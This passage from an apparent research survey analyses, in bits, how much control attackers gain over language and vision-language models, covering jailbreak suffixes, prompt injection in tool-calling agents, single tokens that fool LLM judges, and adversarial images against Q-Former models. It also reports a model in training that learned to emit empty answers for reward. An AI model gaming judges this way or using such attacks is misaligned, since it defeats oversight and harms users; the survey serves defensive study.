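| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| TinyStories | 33 million | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |

Fort calls the ratio "surprisingly constant" and takes this as support for a geometric theory that models are vulnerable because the attacker controls many more input dimensions than are needed to specify the output. But the ratio is only roughly constant. The largest Pythia model has wider vectors than the 1.4-billion model, yet each vector controls fewer tokens. Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 have the same size and vector width, but the multiplier is almost twice as high for Phi-1.5, so training must matter too.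 A designer could use the ratio for a rough estimate but not as a safety limit.

The attacked vectors don't have to be close to the output. On the smallest Pythia model, placing up to 100 tokens of other text between them and the output made no visible difference. Beyond that, control declined slowly, and one vector could still control about 8 tokens across a gap of 2,000 tokens. Fort also reports that attacks on later layers of the model work equally well, which suggests that the extra connectors in Qwen3-VL may be vulnerable too.

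### Vectors compared with tokens

Fort repeated the experiment on the smallest Pythia model with an attacker who could only swap text tokens. The attack took one position at a time, tried every token in the vocabulary, and kept the best. It needed about 8 input tokens to control one output token, so the multiplier was 0.12 instead of 24.2.

Going from vectors to tokens cuts the attacker's capacity by a factor of about 525, from 8,192 bits per position to 15.6, but the attacker's control over the output fell by a factor of only about 200. The token attack therefore used fewer input bits per output bit, 8.3 compared with 21.7 for the vector attack. Fort finds this unsurprising, since the model was trained on tokens and never on vectors like the attacker's. The difference in efficiency might be even larger than measured, because a search that fixes one token at a time can miss better combinations.

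This result is mixed for a designer who wants to replace continuous vectors with a codebook. Tokenisation removed most of the attacker's control, and Fort describes it as in some sense "a very powerful defense", but it reduced control by less than it reduced the number of bits. If a model is trained to read codebook entries, each bit of an entry might also control more of the output than a bit of an arbitrary vector does, in which case the table of nominal capacities would exaggerate the benefit of quantisation.

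Fort gave the attacker an important advantage by allowing perturbations of any size, so the vectors could be unlike anything an image encoder would produce. Other conditions make the attacker look weaker. The search stopped after 300 steps, and the targets were random tokens, which a language model can't predict. However, Fort noticed no big difference with ordinary text in some initial experiments. The models were also tiny compared with current ones, and later work suggests that model size matters a lot.

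### How much text one vector can store

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) studied the same quantity in research on compression, in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. They placed one vector in front of a language model and trained only that vector, keeping the model's weights fixed, until the model predicted a chosen text with at least 99% accuracy. With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector was enough for passages of up to 1,568 tokens from old books. The result was equally good for fan fiction that appeared online after the model's release, so memorised training data can't explain it. For strings of random words, the limit was 792 tokens.

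The difference between prose and random words mostly disappears when capacity is measured in bits. Kuratov and colleagues calculated that the vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text by about 4,900 bits for books, 4,800 for fan fiction and 4,500 for random words. The model can predict much of an ordinary sentence without the vector, which only has to supply the rest. When the model's uncertainty about a text was below its limit, it reproduced the text perfectly.

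A vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each, so about 7% of the nominal capacity was usable. This is 13 or 14 nominal bits per stored bit, close to the range Fort found for Pythia. The amount of text that can be stored grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Sixteen vectors were enough for 7,168 tokens with Llama-3.2-1B, and 32 vectors were enough for 2,016 tokens with a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, which can't process longer text.

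These accuracy figures can overstate how much text the model would reproduce in real use. During the test, the model receives the correct preceding text at every step, even after a mistake, but in real use it has to continue from its own output. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) found that the remaining errors clustered at the first two tokens, where they disrupt all the text that follows. In one set of tests with Llama-3.1-8B, vectors that scored 99% on accuracy reproduced less than 1% of the text when the model had to continue from its own output.

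Tarasov and colleagues fixed this by adding each token to the target only after the model had reproduced all the earlier ones perfectly. Llama-3.1-8B then generated an average of 1,438 tokens from a single vector without error. This used about 4,400 bits of capacity, or 3 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for a random token. At that rate, Q-MLLM's 8,044-bit channel could specify about 2,600 tokens of ordinary prose, if an attacker found a code that the model decodes perfectly.

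All three groups tested Pythia models with 1.4 billion parameters, whose vectors have a nominal capacity of 32,768 bits:

| Measurement | Text | Standard for success | Tokens | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuratov and colleagues | Books | 99% accuracy, with the correct text supplied at each step | 160 | 793 |
| Kuratov and colleagues | Random words | 99% accuracy, with the correct text supplied at each step | 139 | 1,108 |
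| Tarasov and colleagues | Books | No errors when running freely | 430 | 1,639 |
| Tarasov and colleagues, improved search | Books | No errors when running freely | 500 | 1,874 |
| Fort | Random tokens | Half of attempts exactly right | 128 | about 2,005 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because the standards differ. Still, the figure for books more than doubled between Kuratov and colleagues and Tarasov and colleagues, even though the later standard was stricter. Better optimisation probably explains most of the increase. Measurements like these can establish a lower bound on the number of bits an attacker can use, but not an upper bound.

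The model that reads a vector also affects how much the vector can carry. Tarasov and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B down to its first few layers, retrained it briefly, and measured again. One layer could recover 119 tokens from a vector, eight layers 625, and the full 36 layers 774. Similarly, *Memory Tokens* (2025) reports successful reconstruction with models of at least 8 billion parameters and less reliable results with smaller ones. An attacker may therefore be able to get more through the same image channel if a developer connects it to a larger language model, even though the channel's nominal capacity hasn't changed.

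In *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) trained two vectors from which an unmodified model produced hundreds of correct tokens in a single pass, instead of one at a time. The model couldn't use its earlier output as a guide, so the two vectors had to supply everything that distinguishes one text from another. A follow-up, *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens* (2026), found evidence that both vectors hold information about meaning as well as grammar.

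### Dictating text is different from informing the model

A vector that makes a model recite a text doesn't necessarily give the model usable information. Tarasov and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice questions about how a passage continues, with the passage in the prompt. Adding a vector that encoded the same passage lowered accuracy from 62% to 41%, where guessing would give 25%. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test for which the models had to write out their answers, accuracy dropped almost to zero. A random vector in the same place did little harm.

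The damage came from the model's early layers. Blocking these layers from reading the vector left the model unable to recite the text, but its accuracy on the questions recovered. Blocking late layers changed little, although attention to the vector was highest there. A monitor that looks for attacks where attention is highest could therefore miss them.

An attacker who only wants the model to output an exact string, such as a link, doesn't need it to be able to do anything else. Hijacking an agent for a task with several steps is harder, because the agent has to stay competent enough to finish the task. Fort's multiplier and the storage results measure how much exact text an attacker can dictate, so they may overstate what an attacker can achieve on tasks with several steps.

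### How many bits an image can hide

In all of these experiments, the researcher could write any numbers into a vector. Someone who sends an image controls only the pixels, and often has to keep the changes invisible. Research on watermarking deals with these limits. A watermark is a message hidden in an image that a matching decoder can read, for example to mark a picture as AI-generated.

Petrov, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *We Can Hide More Bits*, calculated how long such a message can be. They measured distortion by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when the changes are smaller. Watermarking systems usually aim for more than 40 decibels (dB). At 42 dB, it's possible to change every colour value by up to 2 steps of 255. Petrov and colleagues used this in a simple scheme for a plain grey image of 256 × 256 pixels: write the message in base 5, and let each digit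 set one colour value to −2, −1, 0, +1 or +2 steps from grey. The capacity is

256 × 256 × 3 × log₂ 5 ≈ 456,509 bits

This is the same calculation as for the perturbation budget, with 5 options per value instead of 17. Ordinary code can write and read every one of these bits, so an image's full nominal capacity is usable when the receiver reads pixels exactly. Images with very dark or very bright pixels hold somewhat less, because those values can move in only one direction. In a completely black image, a budget of 8/255 leaves 9 options per value instead of 17.

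Neural networks did far worse on the same task. Petrov and colleagues retrained Video Seal, a leading watermarking model, to hide messages in a single grey image, requiring only low distortion. It managed 512 bits but failed at 1,024. A much simpler network, with one linear layer for writing and one for reading, managed 2,048. When they trained Video Seal on a 32 × 32 image and tiled the result across the full picture, the total rose to 32,768 bits. If they had tested only the original model, they might have concluded that the image could hold little more than 512 bits, when its true capacity was nearly 900 times that.

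Real watermarks also have to survive editing, which greatly reduces how many bits they can carry. Petrov and colleagues calculated conservative lower bounds at 42 dB, using 16 × 16 images and scaling up to 256 × 256. At least 26,000 bits can survive a simplified form of JPEG compression, at least 14,000 can survive a rotation, and about 900 can survive the harshest crop. Compressing every image before it reaches the model would therefore remove much of the hidden capacity, but could still leave room for more bits than Q-MLLM's codebook allows.

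Most built systems fall well below these minimums. Petrov and colleagues trained a much larger version of Video Seal that hides 1,024 bits in ordinary photographs, and about 99% of the bits remain correct after common edits. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) describes a variant that hides 4,096 bits by storing four in the grey level of each 8-pixel block.

Errors reduce the usable message further. *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (2026) models current watermarks as noisy channels in which each element takes one of two values, so no element can carry more than 1 bit. If the decoder misreads a fraction q of the elements, each one carries

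1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q) bits

At an error rate of 0.85%, the average for the larger Video Seal, 1,024 elements can reliably carry about 950 bits if the errors are independent. Likewise, if a language model reads a payload unreliably, the attacker has to use some of the capacity for repetition.

Engineers train a watermark decoder to recover the sender's hidden messages, while a vision-language model learns to describe what people see. The hidden capacity of an image therefore limits how much an attacker could send, but the model may respond to only a small part of that.

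Petrov and colleagues also estimated how many bits an image's visible content needs. Compression models can represent a 256 × 256 image as a 32 × 32 grid of choices from a codebook of 1,024, or 10,240 bits. An image can therefore hide over 40 times as much data as its visible content needs. This is a good argument for codebooks, since a channel of about 10,000 bits might preserve what people see and drop most of the rest. It wouldn't remove visible payloads, such as instructions written on a sign.

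### A worked example

Fort's ratio gives a rough idea of what an attacker could do through a query transformer. Its output has 393,216 bits. At 15 to 25 input bits per output bit, the range for Pythia models, an attacker with full control of that output could dictate

393,216 / 25 ≈ 15,700 bits, to 393,216 / 15 ≈ 26,200 bits

This is about 1,000 to 1,700 tokens, or two to three pages of text, and about 500 tokens at Phi-1's ratio of 49. The capacity limit from compressing an image into 32 vectors is far too loose to rule out an exact-output attack on its own.

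The estimate extrapolates to 32 attacked vectors from results for at most 8, the most Fort plotted for the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. The storage results for 32 vectors on the smaller Pythia model suggest that the proportional law may extend that far. A more serious problem is that Fort's attacker wrote the vectors directly. With a query transformer, the attacker has to find an image that produces the right vectors, and such an image may not exist.

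One of Tarasov and colleagues' experiments shows how much this could matter. With SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, they used a formula to generate each vector from 256 adjustable numbers. When they fitted the formula separately for each text, one vector stored 957 tokens on average. When they fitted it on 50 texts and kept it fixed for new ones, the average was 9 tokens, or 36 bits, although 256 numbers of 16 bits have a nominal capacity of 4,096 bits. A query transformer is also a fixed function, so an attacker may likewise be able to inject few bits through its outputs. However, the language model has been trained to read those outputs, whereas SmolLM2 was not trained to read vectors from the fixed formula.

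For Q-MLLM, the ratio for text tokens is a better guess than the ratio for vectors. At 8.3 input bits per output bit, 8,044 bits would control about 970 bits of output, or 62 tokens, which is enough for a link or a short command. This estimate is even more speculative, because it applies a ratio from one 70-million-parameter text model to image codes.

In the Pythia models, it took about 15 to 24 numbers to dictate one output token. By this measure, a designer who wanted to limit an attacker to a single token would have to cut the query transformer's 24,576 numbers to about 20. Those 20 numbers would also have to carry all the information the language model needs about the picture, including any text the user wants it to read.

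## How few bits does an attack need?

An attacker who wants a model to recite an exact text has to send enough bits to specify that text. But many attacks only have to trigger an action the agent can already take, such as paying an invoice, deleting files or approving a loan, at the wrong moment.

### Content and selection

A content payload carries something the model doesn't have, such as the attacker's account number or the exact wording of a fake notice. A selection payload picks one of the behaviours the model can already produce. If there are M such behaviours, picking one takes log₂ M bits in principle.

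There are a billion nine-digit account numbers, so naming one takes log₂ 10⁹ ≈ 29.9 bits, far more than the 3-bit department field can carry. Making the agent approve a payment instead of holding it takes only 1 bit.

| What the payload must settle | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or refuse a loan | 2 | 1 |
| Which of 16 saved suppliers gets a payment | 16 | 4 |
| Which of 40 tools an agent uses next | 40 | 5.3 |
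| Any nine-digit account number | 1 billion | 29.9 |
| A web address ending in 12 random letters and digits | 36¹² | 62 |
| An exact script of 300 tokens, at 3 bits per token of ordinary prose | about 2⁹⁰⁰ | about 900 |

The number of bits needed for the same goal depends on what the agent can reach. If the attacker's account is already among 16 saved suppliers, selecting it takes 4 bits instead of 30. If the agent can open links, a 62-bit address is enough for it to fetch a whole page of instructions. That page is another channel, so its bits count too, but a designer who looked only at the message containing the link would miss them.

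*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tests a content payload. The attacker controls the output of one tool used by a GPT-4o-mini agent and adds a message to it. The attack succeeds only if a string the attacker chose appears in a later tool call. The string never appeared in 20 trials without the injection. The attack succeeded in 12 of 20 trials when the message was in the first tool result, 4 when it was in the second, 2 when it was in the third, and none when it was in the fourth or fifth. A channel too narrow to carry the string would have prevented all 18 successes, however persuasive the message was.

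### Single symbols that fool a judge

Selection payloads can be extremely short. The clearest measurements come from judges, language models that grade other models' answers. Developers use the judges' verdicts as training rewards. A typical judge reads a question, a reference answer and a response, then outputs YES if the response is correct and NO if it isn't. An attacker who wants a YES has to determine 1 bit.

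Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed the problem when a training run collapsed. The model in training had stopped solving problems and wrote only short openings such as "Solution", which the judge kept rewarding. They then tested ten responses that contain no answer, four of them a single space or punctuation mark. The attacker needs no access beyond the ability to submit a response. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the judges accepted these non-answers at the following rates:

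| Judge | A blank space | A colon | "Let's solve this problem step by step." |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 24.4% | 53.6% |
| o1 | 17.2% | 16.9% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 14.8% | 15.0% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 89.0% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 89.2% | 86.6% |
| Master-RM-7B (retrained judge) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Results varied a lot between benchmarks. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space 57.7% of the time on harder mathematics problems but never on a set of general questions.

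The judge itself probably supplied the missing answer. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B's average rate on GSM8K fell from 87.6% to zero. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) describes a related failure in which another judge filled in an answer in its own reasoning when the response had none, then approved the response.

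Li and colleagues also trained a small model on mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B as the judge. Across 20 runs, the judge approved 13,190 wrong outputs, of which 11,594 were empty. Nobody designed this attack; the model learned during training to give empty outputs because they could earn a reward.

Even a severe cut in capacity might not stop this attack. If a designer restricted responses to a list of 1,000 strings, the channel would carry only about 10 bits, but the attack would still work if the list included a colon. Retraining worked better than this and didn't require narrowing the response field. Zhao and colleagues trained a judge, Master-RM-7B, with 20,000 extra examples of empty openings marked as wrong. Its error rate was at most 2.9% for each of the ten strings on all five benchmarks.

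LLM judges of harmful content have similar weaknesses. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a finding that positive emojis make such judges more likely to call a text harmless, while negative ones make them more likely to call it harmful.

### Success for each extra bit

No single string fools a judge on every question, so an attacker benefits from having several to choose from. Li and colleagues searched for strings of one to seven tokens, using the judge's next-token probabilities to pick candidates. The search took 30 to 40 minutes on one GPU for each combination of judge and dataset. With Llama-3.3-70B as the judge on one set of math problems, they found 936 strings that each fooled it on at least one problem.

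| Strings to choose from | Bits needed to name one | Problems on which at least one string works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 32.7% |
| 2 | 1 | 44.1% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 61.5% |
| 70 | 6.1 | 71.0% |
| 936 | 9.9 | 99.85% |

With fewer than 10 bits of choice, the attacker can fool this judge on nearly every problem. But they have to know which string works on which problem, and they can learn that only by trying strings on the judge or a copy of it. Longer strings didn't work consistently better than shorter ones.

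These strings replaced the whole response. When Li and colleagues instead added each one to the end of a wrong answer, at least one string in the set worked 58.1% of the time on Omni-Judge, a specialised judge, and 27.5% of the time on Llama-3.2-3B. The rate was 23% or less on the Qwen and Gemma judges. A visible wrong answer makes the judge more likely to output NO, and the string has to overcome that.

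In their tests, filtering odd values out of a channel helped much more when the attack relied on those values. Omni-Judge was mostly vulnerable to strings that imitate the special markers around chat messages. Excluding strings with such markers, along with a few suspicious words, lowered the attack's success rate from 30.4% to 1.4%. On Qwen3-30B, the same filter lowered it only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary text worked as well. The word "Okay" followed by a comma got a wrong response approved 50% to 87% of the time, depending on the dataset.

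### Short jailbreaks

A jailbreak also selects between two behaviours, refusing and complying. The attacker still has to state the request, but the extra text that gets it past the model's training can be tiny. For the attack in *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), successful additions averaged 2.28 tokens on DeepSeek R1 8B, an open model, or about 36 bits at 15.6 bits per token. The comparison figures for earlier methods are 20, about 60 and about 480 tokens. The average covers only successful attacks, so it shows that short payloads exist but not how often the attack fails.

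An attacker who can write the first words of the model's answer has an even easier task. In *Blink of an eye* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became much more likely to give a harmful answer after only a few tokens of a compliant phrase, and the model supplied all the harmful details.

There is also some evidence that longer payloads found by search merely select a behaviour. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) used GCG, the gradient attack on text, to make 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, each for a single harmful request, and then tested them on 741 requests. Most suffixes also worked on other requests, though the threshold was only 2% of those tested. A suffix that carried instructions for one particular answer should not work on unrelated requests.

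### Why real attacks are longer than necessary

A jailbreak needs only 1 bit in principle, but GCG typically uses 20 tokens, or about 312 bits, because the attacker doesn't know which inputs work and has to search for one.

Suppose a fraction p of all possible inputs triggers the behaviour, and these inputs are scattered at random. Guessing takes about 1/p attempts on average, and a channel with N values contains about Np working inputs. If p is one in a billion, a 20-bit channel has about a one in a thousand chance of containing a working input, while a 40-bit channel contains about 1,100. The attacker's aim still amounts to 1 bit, but the channel needs about 30 bits before a working input is likely to exist.

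This reasoning applies to nonsense strings but not to values that already mean something to the model. Among the 8 department names, "refunds" triggers a refund by design, so p is one in eight and the attacker doesn't need to search for a value that works.

Most of the 312 bits in a GCG suffix are a by-product of the search. The attack tests about 256,000 (2¹⁸) candidates, so anyone who reran it on the same model with the same random choices could identify the winning suffix with 18 bits. Shortening the suffix afterwards is still difficult because the search fitted its tokens to one another. *Mask-GCG* (2025) finds that about 83% of the tokens in such suffixes have a high impact, and removes only 7.5% of the length. The length of a published attack is therefore poor evidence of how short an attack could be.

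Extra length often helps the search for an attack, because each added token is another place to improve it. In *LARGO* (2025), an attack that uses the model's gradients to write readable suffixes, the success rate against Llama 2 7B rose from 13% with 50 tokens to 19.5% with 100, 42% with 200 and 65% with 300.

But the search method can matter more than the length. In *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026) attacked the same model using only its output probabilities. With 20 tokens and 250,000 tests, a basic random search succeeded 42% of the time, about the same as GCG's 45%. Changing how the search scored candidates and keeping a varied record of earlier candidates, instead of only the latest best one, raised success to 78% with a single prompt.

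The contrast with LARGO is sharper when measured in bits. Readable text is easier to predict than random tokens, so each token carries less information. The predictability figures given for LARGO imply about 6 bits per token for its 50-token suffixes, or roughly 300 bits in total. Twenty arbitrary tokens from Llama 2's vocabulary also carry about 300 bits. The gap between 13% and 78% at the same capacity is too large to be explained only by the two attacks' different sets of requests.

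Success doesn't always rise with length. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025), which studies attacks that add invisible characters to a request, reports that moderate lengths worked best on four models. Nurlanov and colleagues found that 40 to 60 tokens worked best on the model they searched with, but 5 to 20 tokens transferred better to models from OpenAI and Google. They suggest that longer strings fit one model too closely.

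In tests on agents, attack success also showed no simple relation to length, so a designer can't count on a long document to make an injection less effective. In *Divide and Inject* (2026), the attacker splits an instruction into fragments that the agent may reassemble, and adds filler text. Of four filler lengths from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, 8,000 worked best on average. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) examines the legitimate text around an injection. For coding agents running GPT-5.4, injections in longer files succeeded slightly less often, but with only 15 files the correlation of −0.34 could easily be due to chance.

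### A limit on the payload or a harder search

Narrowing a channel sets a hard limit on how much an attacker can send, and it can also make a working input harder to find. Only the limit is permanent, because better search methods can make working inputs easier to find. One such method raised attack success from 42% to 78% with the channel unchanged.

The hard limit helps against content payloads whenever the channel is narrower than the content. Ten bits can't carry an arbitrary account number, however well the attacker searches. Searching for an input that makes the model output chosen text can take more room than the text itself. Fort's token attack needed about 8 input tokens for each output token. The hard limit hardly ever helps against selection payloads, because a channel that leaves the model any choice carries at least 1 bit, which can be enough for a selection.

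Narrowing a channel can even make an attacker's search easier. If a channel has few possible values, a developer can test them all, but so can an attacker with a copy of the system. A 20-bit channel has about a million values, and testing them all takes about as many trials as four GCG runs. The attacker can then find every input that works, so the only remaining protections are the limit on how much content the channel can carry and the harmlessness of the behaviours it can trigger.

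Training can make the search harder without narrowing anything. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, trained five open models to refuse requests with GCG suffixes attached. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success of attacks with up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in all their experiments. Their theory, proved for a much simpler one-layer model, gives a bound on the error that depends on

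√(attack length) / (training length)

By this formula, limiting attackers to suffixes a quarter as long has the same effect as doubling the suffix length used in training. The ratio correlated strongly with attack success on all five models for GCG, the attack used in training, but the correlation was often weak or absent for other suffix attacks. A cap on length also makes it possible to certify a model against short insertions.

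Training on longer suffixes was no more effective against PAIR than training on short ones. PAIR rewords the request in ordinary language, so it doesn't need a strange suffix. On Vicuna-7B, its success rate fell from 84% to 53% after training on 5-token suffixes, and was 55% after training on 50-token ones.

### What the attacker learns from each attempt

A search also depends on information flowing in the opposite direction, from the model back to the attacker. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, study how many attempts an attacker needs. Let T be something the attacker wants to find out, such as a hidden system prompt or whether an attack will succeed, and let Z be what the attacker sees after one query. If each query reveals at most I(Z;T) bits about T, they state that reaching an error rate of ε takes at least

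log₂(1/ε) / I(Z;T) queries

This bound applies to the number of attempts, not to the size of the payload. An attack that takes a thousand queries to find may consist of a single token, and anyone who knows the token can use it on the first try.

The formula is wrong in some cases the theorem covers. Suppose T is a fair yes-or-no question and the model reveals the answer. Each query then yields 1 bit, and one query removes all error. Yet for an error rate of 1%, the formula gives a minimum of 6.6 queries. The proof uses Fano's inequality, a standard result that can't require more than 1 bit in total for a yes-or-no question.

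For a long secret, Kaneko and Baldwin derive a version that does hold. If the secret is equally likely to be any of K strings, the attacker needs at least

((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I(Z;T) queries

For example, an attacker who learns half a bit per query needs at least 58 queries to extract a random nine-digit account number with 99% reliability.

The experiments support the broader claim that attackers need fewer queries when each reply reveals more. They covered three kinds of attack on seven models, including GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and two Llama 4 models. When attackers saw only the answer, success took about a thousand queries. Adding token probabilities reduced this to about a hundred, and showing the model's full reasoning reduced it to a few dozen. For attacks that adapt to the replies, the number of queries was close to inversely proportional to the estimated information per query.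 Attacks that only paraphrased a fixed set of prompts showed no such pattern, because they did not use the information in the replies.

A developer can therefore make a search harder by hiding probabilities and reasoning, or by limiting the number of attempts, without changing the input channel. This has little effect on an attacker who searches on a different model. Nurlanov and colleagues optimised suffixes on open models and then tried up to 20 of them on each closed model. At least one worked for 82.9% of harmful requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 51.2% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 22% on GPT-4 Turbo.

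## Do query transformers resist attacks better than wider connectors?

Models with a query transformer haven't been consistently harder to attack than models with wider connectors, and in some tests they were easier. A query transformer discards more than 90% of the numbers the image encoder produces. But most attacks researchers have tried need only tens of bits, and the remaining numbers carry far more than that.

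### From 257 vectors to 32

Researchers at Salesforce introduced the query transformer, or Q-Former, in 2023 as part of the vision-language model BLIP-2. Its successor InstructBLIP uses one too, as does the open model MiniGPT-4. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *QAVA*, give the sizes for InstructBLIP, which processes an image as follows:

1. The image encoder computes 257 vectors of 1,408 numbers each, one for each of 256 patches and one for the image as a whole.
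2. The Q-Former starts with 32 vectors called queries. Their values come from training and are the same for every image.
3. In a step called cross-attention, the Q-Former compares each query with all 257 image vectors and gives each image vector a weight. It then adds up the image vectors in proportion to their weights.
4. The 32 results also exchange information with one another and with the words of the user's question. The Q-Former repeats the process over several layers and ends with 32 vectors of 768 numbers each.
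5. A final layer projects each of these to 4,096 numbers, the length that the language model uses for text.

For a single query q, cross-attention computes

a_j = exp(q·k_j / √d) / Σ_l exp(q·k_l / √d)

output = Σ_j a_j v_j

Here k_j and v_j are two linear transformations of image vector j, and d is the length of q. The weights a_j add up to 1. An attacker who sends an image can't change the queries, but can change the image vectors by changing the pixels, which affects both the weights a_j and the vectors v_j they multiply.

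The Q-Former reduces the encoder's 361,856 numbers to 24,576, and the last step expands these to 131,072. That step adds no information about the image, because the model computes all 131,072 numbers from the 24,576. Measuring the channel at the language model's input would therefore overstate its width by a factor of about five.

LLaVA-1.5 has a wider connector, a two-layer network that converts each of 576 patch vectors separately, so the language model receives 576 visual tokens instead of 32. A larger image would produce more tokens, whereas a Q-Former produces one output per query, whatever the image size. The Perceiver resampler in DeepMind's Flamingo model also uses learned queries to produce a fixed number of outputs.

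### The same attacks on both designs

In a 2023 experiment, Carlini and colleagues attacked two versions of MiniGPT-4 and the original LLaVA, whose connector was a single linear layer. They started from an image of random pixels and changed it until the model began its reply with a chosen toxic phrase. Every attack succeeded, so an attacker can find images whose Q-Former vectors make the model produce a chosen output, at least when that output is short.

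The average amount of change, measured as L2 distortion (the square root of the sum of all squared changes), was 2.51 and 2.71 for the two versions of MiniGPT-4, compared with 0.86 for LLaVA. The paper describes LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable than the other models, but these figures give a ratio of about three.

This is weak evidence for the Q-Former. The attack stopped as soon as it succeeded instead of searching for the smallest change that would work. The results for MiniGPT-4 also varied a lot, with standard deviations of 1.45 and 2.12. A third design, LLaMA Adapter, which feeds image information into the language model through learned prompts, needed the largest change, 3.91.

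Zhao and colleagues, who developed the codebook defence Q-MLLM, also tested four ordinary models for comparison. One of their attacks, ImgJP, alters an image so that the model agrees to harmful requests, and they tested it on 520 of them. Another, VAA, optimises an image on 40 harmful prompts. FigStep writes the forbidden request into the picture as text, and MM-SafetyBench illustrates harmful requests with generated pictures. The table gives the percentage of attempts that each model resisted:

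| Attack | InstructBLIP (Q-Former) | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-NeXT-8B | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP, up to 8/255 | 60.2 | 58.5 | 65.7 | 70.4 |
| ImgJP, up to 16/255 | 53.7 | 54.4 | 55.6 | 58.0 |
| ImgJP, no limit | 33.2 | 26.2 | 53.8 | 57.3 |
| VAA, no limit | 55.0 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 75.0 |
| FigStep | 43.2 | 43.0 | 62.2 | 67.8 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 66.4 | 64.8 | 61.6 | 76.3 |

InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 are the closest pair, since both use 7-billion-parameter versions of the Vicuna language model. At the two smaller budgets they are within two points of each other, and each model leads at one of them. Without a limit, InstructBLIP resisted 7 points more, or about 36 of the 520 requests. That could be a small real advantage, but the paper doesn't report how much results vary between repeated attacks. On VAA, the 5-point gap is two requests if the test used the same 40 prompts.

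The three models without a Q-Former differ from one another much more, ranging from 26.2% to 57.3% with no limit on ImgJP. They also have different language models, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the resistance of undefended models to the language model's safety training.

The FigStep results are almost identical for InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5. This attack works only if the model can read the words in the picture, and InstructBLIP's 32 vectors evidently carried them well enough.

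### Aiming at the Q-Former's output

A white-box attacker usually computes gradients from the model's answer back to the pixels. In QAVA, Zhang and colleagues instead computed them from the Q-Former's output. They gave the Q-Former a clean image and an altered copy, along with a few random questions unrelated to the picture. They then adjusted the copy's pixels, by at most 8/255, to push the 32 output vectors as far as possible from their clean values.

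The test used 32 images with 50 questions each. QAVA lowered InstructBLIP's score from 78.0 to 44.9, even though the attack had used only 10 random questions. An end-to-end attack with 25 random questions lowered the score only to 54.5. An end-to-end attack that used the 50 test questions lowered the score slightly more than QAVA did, to 42.4, but it took 7,788 seconds and 32.6 gigabytes of GPU memory. QAVA took 387 seconds and 6.3 gigabytes.

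The attack that stops at the Q-Former did more damage than the end-to-end attack with random questions on six of the eight Q-Former models tested, but less on the other two, both versions of BLIP-2. On InstructBLIP, it had no advantage when the attacker knew the test questions. Its main benefit is that the attacker doesn't need to know what the user will ask.

QAVA is an example of suppression. The attacker makes the summary inaccurate without choosing what replaces the correct content, and the Q-Former's limited capacity doesn't prevent that.

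Images made with QAVA also work on other models that have a Q-Former. When Zhang and colleagues built them on seven other versions of BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, the 7-billion-parameter InstructBLIP scored between 43.4 and 48.1, about the same as under direct attack. LLaVA-1.5 was more resistant. Its score fell from 78.3 to between 63.9 and 68.8, even though the attack included extra techniques to help it transfer.

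The same contrast appears in captioning. Zhang and colleagues scored captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches ones written by people. Attack images crafted using InstructBLIP reduced MiniGPT-4's score by 80% to 86%, and LLaVA's by 26% to 32%. But MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP also share an image encoder, EVA-CLIP, while LLaVA uses a different one. The shared encoder could explain much of the transfer.

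### Making the model describe a different picture

*Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses a Q-Former. The attack aims to make a model describe a picture according to a false caption the attacker has chosen, such as "A blue passenger train on a track". It is a black-box attack, so it runs on a substitute model and relies on transfer to the target model.

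The substitute combines the victim's image encoder with a Q-Former that has completed only the first of its two training stages. In that stage, the Q-Former trains on pairs of images and captions and is not yet connected to a language model. It learns to produce vectors that resemble a matching caption's vector, to help generate the caption, and to recognise whether an image and a caption belong together. The attack reuses these three tasks, but keeps the caption fixed and changes the pixels until the image matches it.

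Cao and colleagues used 1,000 images and a budget of 8/255, and had GPT-4 judge whether each description matched the false caption. The table compares their attack with two of the alternatives they tested, neither of which uses a Q-Former. SU comes from research on image classifiers. MF-ii makes the encoder's summary of the image resemble that of a picture generated from the target caption.

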